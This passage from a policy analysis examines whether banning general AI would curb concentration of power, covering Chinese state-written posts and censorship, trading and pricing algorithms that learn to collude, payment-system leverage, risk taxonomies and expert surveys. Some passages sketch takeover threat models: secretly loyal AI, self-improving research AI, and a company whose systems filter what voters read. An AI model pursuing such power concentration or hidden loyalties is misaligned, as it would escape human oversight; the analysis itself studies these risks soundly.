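China's government also writes its own social media posts. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested the long-held assumption that the government paid commenters to argue with critics. They used a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails covered 2013 and 2014 and contained nearly 44,000 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary citizens.

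Hardly any of the posts were part of an argument. About 80% were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs or good wishes for the country's future. The posts also came in bursts, often when officials feared protest, for example after a bombing at Urumqi's railway station in 2014. King, Pan and Roberts infer that the government aimed to change the subject, since arguing keeps attention on a grievance even if the government's side wins.

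The researchers estimated that officials across China wrote about 448 million such posts a year. The figure rests on one district's archive and on assumptions about how typical that district was. The study shows what officials did but not whether it worked, because no one could compare places that had the posts with similar places that didn't.

In earlier work, the same researchers found that China's censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that might lead people to gather in the street. Censorship and distraction used this way make it harder for people to learn that others would join them in a protest, without changing their opinions. In Granovetter's model, protests depend on that knowledge.

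Censorship suits an incumbent better than persuasion does. A censor only has to delay a message until the moment for acting on it has passed, while a persuader has to win people's attention, answer opponents and do it again once the effect fades. Opponents can also buy the same chatbot as the government, but they can't delete the government's posts. Censorship and distraction therefore mainly help people who already hold power to keep it. A plotter who doesn't yet control the network has to rely on persuasion, and the evidence that persuasion works is weaker.

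The advantage has limits. The protests that followed the Urumqi fire in 2022 spread because people shared videos faster than censors could remove them, and Yang's experiment suggests that a censorship program loses accuracy in this kind of crisis. No one has measured how much longer censorship keeps a government in power.

### The tools each ban would remove

The strict ban and the limited ban differ more for propaganda than for cameras or drones.

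| Tool | Type | Strict ban | Limited ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranking | Narrow | Legal | Legal |
| Advertisement targeting | Narrow | Legal | Legal |
| Censorship program trained only to flag posts | Narrow | Legal | Legal |
| Language model that writes posts or articles | General-purpose | Forbidden | Legal |
| Conversational persuader | General-purpose | Forbidden | Probably legal |

The last row is uncertain because the models are arguably superhuman at persuading people by text. In the first two 2026 experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. A chatbot that approached voters on its own would also be fairly autonomous, but the limited ban still wouldn't cover it if regulators measured skill across many tasks, as Aguirre does for general systems.

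Developers might try to build a narrow persuader under the strict ban, but the precedent is discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that IBM's Project Debater, which was built only to debate, could not match professional debaters. To argue with strangers about topics as different as hospitals and immigration, a program needs much of what makes a language model general. Kokotajlo was probably right that persuasion doesn't need general AI, but the chatbots and coaches he described do seem to need general-purpose models.

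Working America, a canvassing organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters would respond, then sent its canvassers to them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. Narrow software could help identify those voters, but people held the conversations. The method worked only in some elections and required a large organisation.

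His third premise, that a few movements will get most of the benefit, also doesn't fit a world where a small open model can be trained to match a leading one. The limited ban would leave such models available to everyone, including the opposition. Control of the platforms is much harder to copy, and neither ban would affect it.

For a government that relies on distraction, the strict ban would mostly mean higher staff costs. Writing 448 million posts a year would take about 36,000 full-time writers, if each wrote 50 posts a day for 250 days. China had officials write the posts alongside their other work. A language model could replace nearly all of these writers, and it would also remove a source of leaks. Researchers know about Zhanggong's posts only because the officials had to email them to the propaganda office, and somebody leaked the emails.

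## Evidence from markets: trading, pricing and control of payments

A company with no police or army could still try to buy the support a ruler needs. Narrow AI seems well suited to earning the money in financial markets, because a trading program has an obvious goal, to increase its profit, and can make millions of trades without persuading anyone.

### What the fastest traders earn

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges at £10.00, and good news lifts it to £10.02 on one of them. Anyone can gain 2p a share by buying on the other exchange before sellers there cancel their old offers. Every trading firm can see the opportunity, so the fastest one takes it. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

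*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how much these races are worth. Ordinary market data record only the winner's trade, so the study used all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the losers' failed orders. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

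Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Extrapolating to share trading worldwide, they get about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, their central estimate was $7 billion.

Firms have to pay for the speed race out of these winnings. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm must buy faster equipment because its rivals do, and competition removes the extra profit. Earnings were already falling by 2013, when *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* cited an estimate that all high-frequency traders together made no more than $1.25 billion in 2012.

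Exchanges could also collect orders for a fraction of a second and process them together, so that being a few millionths of a second faster would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage, the practice of profiting from such speed advantages, would reduce investors' trading costs, excluding fees, by 17%.

### Why successful funds stay small

Slower strategies have a different limit, because buying shares raises their price and so reduces the profit from even a correct prediction. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a $10.00 share will soon be worth $10.10, and every 100,000 shares it buys push the price up by one cent. For simplicity, assume it pays the final price for every share. If it buys 500,000 shares, it pays $10.05 each and earns $25,000. If it buys a million, it pays $10.10 each and earns nothing.

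Rivals reduce the profit further. If equally good programs each buy the amount that earns them the most given what the others buy, two programs would earn about $22,000 in total, and ten would earn about $8,000.

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is probably the most successful example of automated trading. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, it returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to $1.6 trillion in ten years and about $250 trillion in twenty, more than twice the world's annual output.

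That didn't happen, because the fund paid out its profits. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, believed its algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. Fortune (2024) reports that he stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and kept the fund at around $10 billion. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) explains that Medallion pays out nearly all its profits to stay small.

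Renaissance also runs larger funds for outsiders, which hold their investments for longer. According to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, an algorithm is more likely to be right about prices over short periods, but less money can be invested. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the firm's public funds had double-digit losses.

### A ceiling on trading wealth

These figures allow a rough estimate of what one superhuman trading firm could earn. The first column of the table adds the central estimate for speed races to a year of Medallion's average return on $10 billion. The second column is deliberately generous. It uses the top of the range for races in shares, assumes that races in all other markets, including currencies and bonds, are worth nine times as much, and adds ten times that Medallion return.

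| Yearly income | Based on the estimates above | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Speed races in shares | $5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Speed races in other markets | Not counted | $75.6 billion |
| Slower strategies | $6.6 billion | $66 billion |
| Total | $11.6 billion | $150 billion |
| Share of US federal spending, about $7 trillion | 0.17% | 2.1% |

Both columns assume that the firm wins every race, pays no costs or taxes, and keeps finding people to trade with even though they always lose, and that regulators never change the rules. Even then, the generous total would pay for only about eight days of US federal spending.

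The multipliers in the second column are guesses, and the first column is certainly too low. Jane Street, one American trading firm, took in about $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024, much of it from standing ready to buy from and sell to other investors. A better program might also find profits that nobody has found. But the largest opportunities are in long-term investing, such as predicting which industries will grow over the next decade. That takes a broad understanding of technology, politics and people, which a narrow system lacks.

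Most governments spend less than $150 billion a year, so the firm could be richer than the state it was based in. But it would earn most of its money on exchanges in a few large economies, whose regulators could shut it out. The ceiling doesn't apply to a company that outgrows the state by replacing labour in general, but that would require general AI.

### How pricing programs learn not to compete

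A firm whose growth is limited by the size of its market might still overcharge everyone in it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated two-firm market. Each program set one of 15 prices based on what both firms had charged in the previous period. It kept a table of 3,375 estimates of immediate and later profit, one for each price it could charge after each possible pair of previous prices.

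After each period, the program updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight later profits get. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

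A program that undercuts its rival gains customers for a period. But the rival learns to respond by cutting its own price, so both earn less until they gradually raise their prices again. By trial and error, each program learns that undercutting reduces its overall profit. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

The programs earned profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If a firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, it would earn $170 to $190 with these programs. Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, so retaliation could not deter them from cutting prices. These earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Collusion weakened as more firms joined the market but remained substantial with three or four.

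With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, although prices started to rise much earlier. That would take more than 19 months if prices changed every minute, or more than 2,300 years if they changed daily. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, adds that the firms have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though a different pricing rule would earn more. Competitors would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate that closely. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that competition authorities should worry mainly about people who use software to run a cartel.

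The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German fuel stations. Stations could easily buy pricing software from 2017, but the researchers didn't know which ones had, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the chains' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

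In the 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should have helped stations without competitors too. There is no direct evidence that the stations or their suppliers colluded.

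The harm to drivers was limited. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add a little over 2 cents. Both stations earned higher margins, and neither gained any power to drive the other out.

### Trading programs that hold back

Traders can also profit by competing less. In the example of the $10.00 share, two rival programs would together earn $25,000 instead of $22,000 if each bought only 250,000 shares. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated trading programs can learn to trade less in this way without communicating.

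The trading programs colluded in two ways. In calm markets, they learned to trade aggressively whenever the price moved too far from the level that was profitable for all of them, and the threat of losing profits deterred them from deviating. In noisy markets, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A program that tried a large trade and lost money by chance would abandon the strategy and never learn that it was usually profitable. Because all the programs became too cautious, they all earned more.

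Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. The distinction matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but other investors lose money either way. A bigger limitation is that the study is a simulation in which every program used the same algorithm with the same settings.

Dou and colleagues argue that firms might avoid better algorithms because their rivals would upgrade too, and everyone's profits would shrink. But a firm that was sure nobody could copy its algorithm would have no reason to avoid a better one. Collusion is therefore a poor way for one firm to gain power, because colluding firms share the market.

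### The RealPage cases

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that landlords gave the company private data on their rents, discounts and vacancies. RealPage allegedly used the data to suggest higher rents and pressed landlords to accept its suggestions automatically. If the allegations are true, RealPage connected the competing landlords, so its software didn't have to learn to collude.

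Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that estimated overcharges ranged from 2% to 13%, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. The landlords deny wrongdoing, the court hasn't ruled on the allegations, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue.

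The US Justice Department has settled separately with RealPage, and a judge approved the agreement in May (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but must stop using confidential data to help landlords set rents (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). Several states are still suing, and in the autumn a court refused to dismiss their case.

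RealPage has had some success in resisting. A federal court has temporarily stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing part of a law against such software (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). A judge has also cancelled the March 2027 date for a trial in Washington, D.C. (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The company can therefore delay and sometimes block its opponents, but it relies on courts that can also rule against it.

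### Damage without control

Manipulating a market can do far more sudden damage than overcharging tenants. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, wiping out nearly $1 trillion, and mostly recovered the same afternoon. US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. He had helped disrupt the world's largest stock market, but he could not control what happened next.

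Traders can humiliate a government without gaining the power to govern. In September 1992, George Soros's fund made about $1 billion by betting that Britain couldn't keep the pound at its fixed rate against other European currencies. Britain gave up the fixed rate. The governing Conservatives lost their reputation for economic competence, and in 1997 they lost an election. Soros did not gain control of the Treasury or choose the next government. His bet also worked because many other investors were selling pounds, and he couldn't have controlled what they traded next.

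A manipulator depends on access to the market, which a regulator can withdraw. In July 2025 India's market regulator temporarily barred Jane Street from trading and ordered it to hand over about $567 million, alleging that it had manipulated a share index. Jane Street denied this, but had to deposit the money before it could trade again.

Damage to markets might still help someone seize power indirectly, for instance if a president used a crash as an excuse for emergency rule. But the president would need officials and soldiers to enforce it, and a trading program can't supply them.

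### How money becomes political power

Influencing a government costs much less than running one. Companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2024. Even the lower total in the ceiling calculation, $11.6 billion, is more than twice that amount.

Profits from Renaissance's trading algorithms have helped fund both sides of US politics. Robert Mercer, then the firm's co-chief executive, gave about $25 million to conservative candidates and groups during the 2016 election campaign. He had also helped finance Breitbart News, a right-wing website, and Cambridge Analytica, which claimed it could target voters by personality. Simons gave about as much to the Democratic side, and neither man could stop the other from spending.

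Money probably has the most influence over technical rules that few voters follow. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the few firms winning speed races have a strong incentive to keep the present system. In 2015, economists proposed that exchanges process orders in batches, but most large exchanges still process them one at a time. This doesn't prove that lobbying prevented the change, since exchanges have their own reasons to avoid it. But a rich firm might preserve this kind of advantage for decades, even without enough influence to decide a presidential election.

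An owner can also buy an audience. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, for $44 billion in 2022 with a fortune made from cars and rockets. Narrow AI makes such a purchase more valuable because the owner can change what millions of people see by adjusting one ranking program. In the experiment on X's feed, however, the algorithm changed opinions on some questions but not party loyalty.

Narrow AI probably adds most to the power that suppliers have over states that depend on them. A payments company, for example, can train its fraud detection on years of customers' transactions, which a new competitor doesn't have. The government may then struggle to replace the company quickly, as it may with a supplier of surveillance software. The company could use this dependence to get better contracts, weaker rules or protection from prosecution.

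Governments can break this dependence if they have time. After the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own system for processing domestic card payments. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, their cards issued by Russian banks kept working inside the country.

A government can also act against the owner of a payment system. Alipay, the payment app of China's Ant Group, had about a billion users when Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within two weeks, the authorities stopped Ant from selling about $37 billion of shares, and in January 2023 the company announced that Ma would give up control. Ant's data and credit-scoring software didn't protect him, because the government could give the company orders and use the police to enforce them.

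An American or European government would find it harder to act so quickly, because a company could challenge it in court and lobby the legislature. A small, poor state might have no alternative supplier. In either case, the owner could remain influential for a long time. To become impossible to remove, he would also need the people who enforce court orders to side with him.

### Cutting people off

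A state that already controls the police can use bank accounts, work permits and train tickets to punish people without arresting them. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a pandemic health app in a similar way.

In April 2022, several rural Chinese banks, most of them in Henan province, stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou to complain found that their health codes had turned red, which marked them as infection risks and barred them from public transport and most buildings. The city's disciplinary authorities later confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, some of whom weren't in the city, and they punished five officials.

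The red codes delayed the protest but didn't end it. On 10 July, around a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat many of them. The next day, regulators announced they would start repaying customers with smaller deposits. The threat was probably weaker because the depositors had already lost access to their savings.

Zhengzhou's officials didn't need AI for this, because the app already let them change a person's code and they knew whom they wanted to stop. Narrow AI could help a government choose targets when it doesn't already know whom to stop. The hypothetical program that flagged about 101,000 people in a city of 10 million would have kept 900 police officers busy for a year. Freezing 101,000 bank accounts would take only a list and the banks' cooperation. Freezing accounts would save a ruler far more labour than better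 face matching would, because it would replace some of the arrests.

But like mass arrests, freezing the accounts could provoke a revolt, since 101,000 people would have the same grievance on the same morning. Relatives could also lend them money, and the ruler would depend on bank managers to keep the accounts frozen.

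## Which concentration risks in AI-risk taxonomies survive a ban on general AI

Most published lists of AI risks include concentration of power, but they describe different dangers. Some describe a police state with better surveillance, which a ban on general AI would do little to prevent. Others describe a company that has replaced its entire staff with software, and a ban would do a great deal to prevent that.

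### How five documents describe concentration

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats concentration of power as a form of malicious use. It describes a government that locks in its control by combining surveillance, persuasive AI and autonomous weapons. Such a government needs far fewer willing officials than earlier dictatorships did, because machines process the information. The paper adds that AI could keep a regime in power after its leader dies, which is when many dictatorships have been vulnerable. It doesn't specify how general the AI would have to be. Narrow AI can handle surveillance and weapons, but it can't govern after the dictator's death.

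According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of the risks into 24 types. One type is power centralisation, in which power and resources flow to whoever owns or can use powerful AI. Surveillance, censorship and propaganda fall under a second type, and autonomous weapons under a third. Each risk is listed only under its most relevant type, so a reader who looks only at power centralisation will miss the risks from surveillance and autonomous weapons.

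The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes narrow systems such as face matchers. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, about the danger of many users depending on a few companies' models. The 2026 edition has no such section, and its discussions of manipulation and human autonomy come closest to the subject.

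Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call concentration a systemic risk because it can result from many separate decisions without anyone planning it. Companies with more data build better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models. Grey and Segerie fear that people will eventually need those models for banking or healthcare, much as they now need a phone number. States gain power through surveillance and through software that takes decisions away from officials. The argument about states doesn't require general AI, and it relies partly on the finding by Beraja and colleagues that police contracts helped Chinese companies develop more software.

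The 80,000 Hours profile depends most on general AI. It describes three routes to extreme concentration: power grabs, economic forces, and "epistemic interference", or damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. All three rely mainly on AI workforces far larger than any human staff. In its invented example, a US company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029 and wins seats on a government council that controls American AI. By 2035, Apex's systems and those of one other firm filter nearly everything that voters and officials read. The executives could seize control of the council but don't need to. Either ban would stop this scenario once Apex's AI began to surpass its human researchers.

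The documents also differ in how long the concentration has to last. Grey and Segerie would count surveillance that gives a government authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic rather than existential, because those people might still recover. They reserve "existential" for outcomes such as a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost every realistic way of regaining influence. They point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, but evidence of severe harm doesn't show that the harm would be permanent.

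### Which mechanisms each ban would remove

The table below combines the mechanisms from these documents. A mechanism "survives" if the ban leaves nearly everything it depends on, "survives in part" if the ban leaves a weaker version, and is "largely removed" if only traces would remain. The ratings apply the first test, whether the mechanism works without general AI, separately to each ban. The last column also reflects whether anyone has observed an effect and whether the mechanism could give lasting control.

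| Mechanism | Seizure or entrenchment | Strict ban | Limited ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the population | Entrenchment | Survives | Survives | Face matching is narrow, and Beraja and colleagues linked it to less unrest |
| Watching officials and officers | Entrenchment | Survives | Survives | Human Rights Watch documented an app that monitored its own users, but nobody has tested whether such tools prevent coups |
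| Censoring posts and ranking feeds | Entrenchment | Survives | Survives | Both tasks are narrow, though Yang found that repression makes AI censors less accurate |
| Profiting from pricing, trading and payments | Mainly entrenchment | Survives | Survives | Assad and colleagues found higher fuel margins, but governments can still overrule the owners |
| Automating officials' decisions | Entrenchment | Survives in part | Survives | Narrow software can apply fixed rules, while language models could also read letters and draft orders |
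| Using weapons that can't refuse orders | Both | Survives in part | Survives in part | CSIS found that people usually still choose the targets, and a ruler needs troops to hold the streets |
| Persuading or advising people in conversation | Both | Largely removed | Survives | This needs a language model, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect faded within months |
| Controlling the models that everyone relies on | Entrenchment | Largely removed | Survives | Only the strict ban forbids the models |
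| Replacing human labour in general | Both | Largely removed | Survives in part | Narrow systems replace particular tasks, while general-purpose models can affect many occupations at once |
| Building robot armies or secretly loyal AI | Seizure | Largely removed | Largely removed | The scenarios by Davidson and colleagues need machines that can handle unforeseen situations |
| Gaining a runaway lead in AI research | Seizure | Largely removed | Largely removed | The lead comes from AI that outperforms human researchers and improves itself |
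| Ruling after the ruler's death | Entrenchment | Largely removed | Largely removed | A narrow system can't govern for a dead leader |

The four mechanisms that survive the strict ban intact mainly help people who already hold power. Robot armies and a runaway research lead are the two that could let a small group overpower a democracy without many human allies, and neither ban leaves them in a form usable for seizing power. Weapons are the main exception to this division, because even a drone running narrow AI could help a plotter who already had crews and some troops.

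None of the mechanisms that survive a ban has clearly passed the third test, which is giving a ruler or company lasting control. Surveillance of the population has the best evidence of an effect, but that evidence concerns local unrest. Frantz and colleagues found no firm evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power. Surveillance of officers could matter more, since insiders remove so many rulers, but there is much less evidence for it.

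The rating for labour under the limited ban is debatable. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that about 34% of the tasks in current jobs could be done remotely, and that automating even some of this work could make the economy two to ten times as large. Much of this remote work is reading, writing and programming, which a general-purpose model could do without being superhuman at everything. 80,000 Hours estimates that automating mental work alone could bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year. However, people would still supervise the models and do physical work, so workers would keep some bargaining power.

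The limited ban could also make control of general-purpose models less concentrated. A cap on training would stop the leading company from pulling further ahead by building larger models, while its rivals could keep catching up until they reached the cap. But large companies can more easily afford the safety cases and audits that Aguirre would require, so these requirements might make it harder for new companies to join the leaders.

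### How the remaining share depends on what counts most

Counting the rows in the table would misstate how much of the risk survives a ban, because a runaway lead in AI research might matter more than all pricing programs combined. The surviving share also depends on how heavily one weighs new seizures of power in democracies against the further entrenchment of existing autocracies.

Suppose that the strict ban would leave 15% of the risk of AI-enabled seizure in democracies and 60% of the risk that AI further entrenches autocracies. Suppose that the limited ban would leave 30% and 80%. These numbers are invented, as are the weights below. The calculation is:

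remaining share = (weight on seizure × share of seizure risk left) + (weight on entrenchment × share of entrenchment risk left)

| Weight on seizure | Weight on entrenchment | Left under strict ban | Left under limited ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 55% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 70% |

The strict ban removes about three-quarters of the risk if seizure gets most of the weight, but only about half if entrenchment does. Two people could therefore agree on every rating in the earlier table and still disagree about whether a ban would solve most of the problem.

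A seizure of power in a powerful democracy could lead to control of much of the world, which might be a reason to favour the first row. Some evidence also suggests that democracies are at risk. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. When rapid progress wasn't assumed, the median expert expected about as many authoritarian states among the ten largest economies as there are now. These forecasts don't separate the effects of narrow and general AI, so they can't replace the invented percentages.

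The last row would make more sense to someone who cares most about the billions of people already living without free elections. AI could do these people enormous harm by keeping an existing dictatorship in place for another generation, even if it never helped create a new one.

The percentages compare the risk under a ban with the risk if general AI goes ahead. They don't measure the chance that a particular ruler will stay in power, much of which has nothing to do with AI and would remain under either ban.

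### What AI researchers worry about

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that between 69% and 72% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that authoritarian rulers might use AI to control their populations over the next thirty years. The figure in the previous survey was 73%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, so concern has hardly changed.

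More researchers worried about false information (83%) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%). Only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. This suggests that many AI researchers fear what rulers will do with AI more than what AI will do on its own. But the percentages measure how many people were concerned, not how likely they thought each outcome was, and they don't show whether respondents had narrow or general AI in mind.

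The respondents may also be unusual. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues, and only about one in ten responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in those venues.

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate all 24 types of risk in the MIT repository, then let them see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. Power centralisation was among the five types with the highest expected severity over the next five years. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions short of a ban on general AI.

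That 10% covers more than the chance of a permanent dictatorship, because the study's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. An expert who expected a few companies to cause huge financial losses could have given the same rating as one who expected a world government nobody could remove. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad.

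*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is more clearly about general AI. In it, 25 researchers discuss what might happen if AI took over AI research. They most often raised concerns about concentration of power and rapid progress in secret. Both bans would directly target this route to concentrated power, provided they also stopped secret projects.

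In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers for the main danger of the next decade. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 28.2% chose structural effects, a category that included power concentrating in a few companies, economic disruption and weaker institutions. Another 37.9% chose malicious uses. Respondents worried about companies might have meant anything from control of a payments network to a monopoly on AGI, so we can't tell from the survey how much of this concern a ban on general AI would address.

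### Aguirre's case for stopping general AI first

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that halting smarter-than-human AGI and superintelligence is the first and most important step against concentration of power, because such systems could directly replace people and whole organisations. A company or government that controlled these systems would gain the power those people used to have, and if nobody controlled them, the systems would gain it themselves.

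The systems he would allow, unlike those he would ban, leave people with work to do and decisions to make. He expects AI tools to displace a great deal of labour over several years but to replace far fewer jobs completely. He cites economic modelling in which wages rise while machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines can replace too many workers outright. A society that stopped before that point could have higher productivity without the collapse in wages.

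This argument is strong for seizing power, since most of the routes to an AI-enabled coup depend on replacing people who could refuse to take part or expose the plot. It is weaker for entrenching power, because an autocrat already has enough people to run a narrow surveillance system. If seizure matters most, stopping general AI may still be the most important single step, but it would leave many autocrats with the tools they use now.

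Aguirre doesn't claim that this first step would be enough. He doubts that releasing models for anyone to download would spread power, since free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. Users can also remove the safety restrictions from such models. He would instead encourage public bodies and non-profits to develop AI, as Mozilla develops a web browser. Regulation and certification would help make commercial products useful to their customers instead of exploitative.

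He also wants companies to pay the people who supply their data, and governments to consider buying shares in large AI companies and paying the dividends to the public. For example, if a fund owned 20% of a company that paid $100 billion a year in dividends, a country of 100 million people could receive $200 each. The payments would spread some of the wealth, but they wouldn't give anyone a say in how the company used its software. For that, the fund would need voting rights and managers independent of both the company and the government.

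Aguirre's most original proposal is an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests first, much as a lawyer must for a client. Such assistants could help people deal with large companies and bureaucracies that have their own AI. They would have to be widely available, and providers could not secretly use them to watch or manipulate users.

These measures would do more to distribute power in a democracy than to take it from an autocrat. An autocracy can't provide democratic oversight of public AI, and a ruler who controls the courts won't let people sue over a disloyal assistant. Aguirre thinks today's AI tools are probably manageable if people have the will and can coordinate, because "Decent human institutions, empowered by AI tools, can do it." But such institutions are rarest in the countries where narrow AI is most likely to entrench a ruler.

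80,000 Hours lists different remedies, none of which is a ban. Several are designed for general AI, such as training models to obey the law and testing them for secret loyalties. These would do little about a face matcher, which can't judge whether an arrest is lawful. Stronger protection for whistleblowers and more transparency about how organisations use AI would help with narrow systems too, because police officers and engineers could reveal how a government was using them.

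### Whether enforcement would require mass surveillance

A government would have to detect people who broke the ban, which could give it an excuse to monitor everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more general version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If people invented a technology that could destroy civilisation, and almost anyone could use it, preventing disaster might require constant surveillance. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI searched the recordings for dangerous activity. He recognised that such a system could also help a tyrant.

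Narrow AI could do much of that search. To stop people from building general AI, a government might therefore use the same kind of surveillance that the strict ban still allows. Even if the officials running it were honest, a later ruler could use the same system against political opponents.

But the two bans would need very different amounts of monitoring. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A developer would need about 80,000 such chips to reach Aguirre's training cap of 10²⁷ operations in a year, but only about 95 to reach the European threshold of 10²³ in a month. Inspectors could look for the first project by checking chip sales, power supplies and large data centres, while the second could fit in a small company's server room.

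The strict ban would also have to cover models that people had already downloaded, since a small one can run on a personal computer. Those copies would remain even if developers stopped training new models. To find them all, police would have to search people's devices or monitor what they ran. A government could instead prosecute only people who sold access to old copies, but then it would not be fully enforcing the strict ban.

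Enforcing the limited ban would still require some control over computing, and that control could be dangerous. Keep The Future Human proposes security mechanisms built into chips. If a single ministry could use them to switch off any large data centre, it could threaten companies or newspapers that depended on one. Governments could reduce this danger by recording only how much computing a project used, requiring a court order to interrupt it, and dividing control among several authorities. But as developers found ways to train capable models with less computing, inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller projects.

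### Exemptions for governments

A government might ban general AI for everyone else but keep it for its own army or intelligence service. This could concentrate power more than no ban at all, because the exempt agency would have no legal competitors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar inequality, since it recognises five states as nuclear powers. But unlike nuclear weapons, general AI could do much of a government's ordinary work, including the work of tax officials and of the police who arrest opponents.

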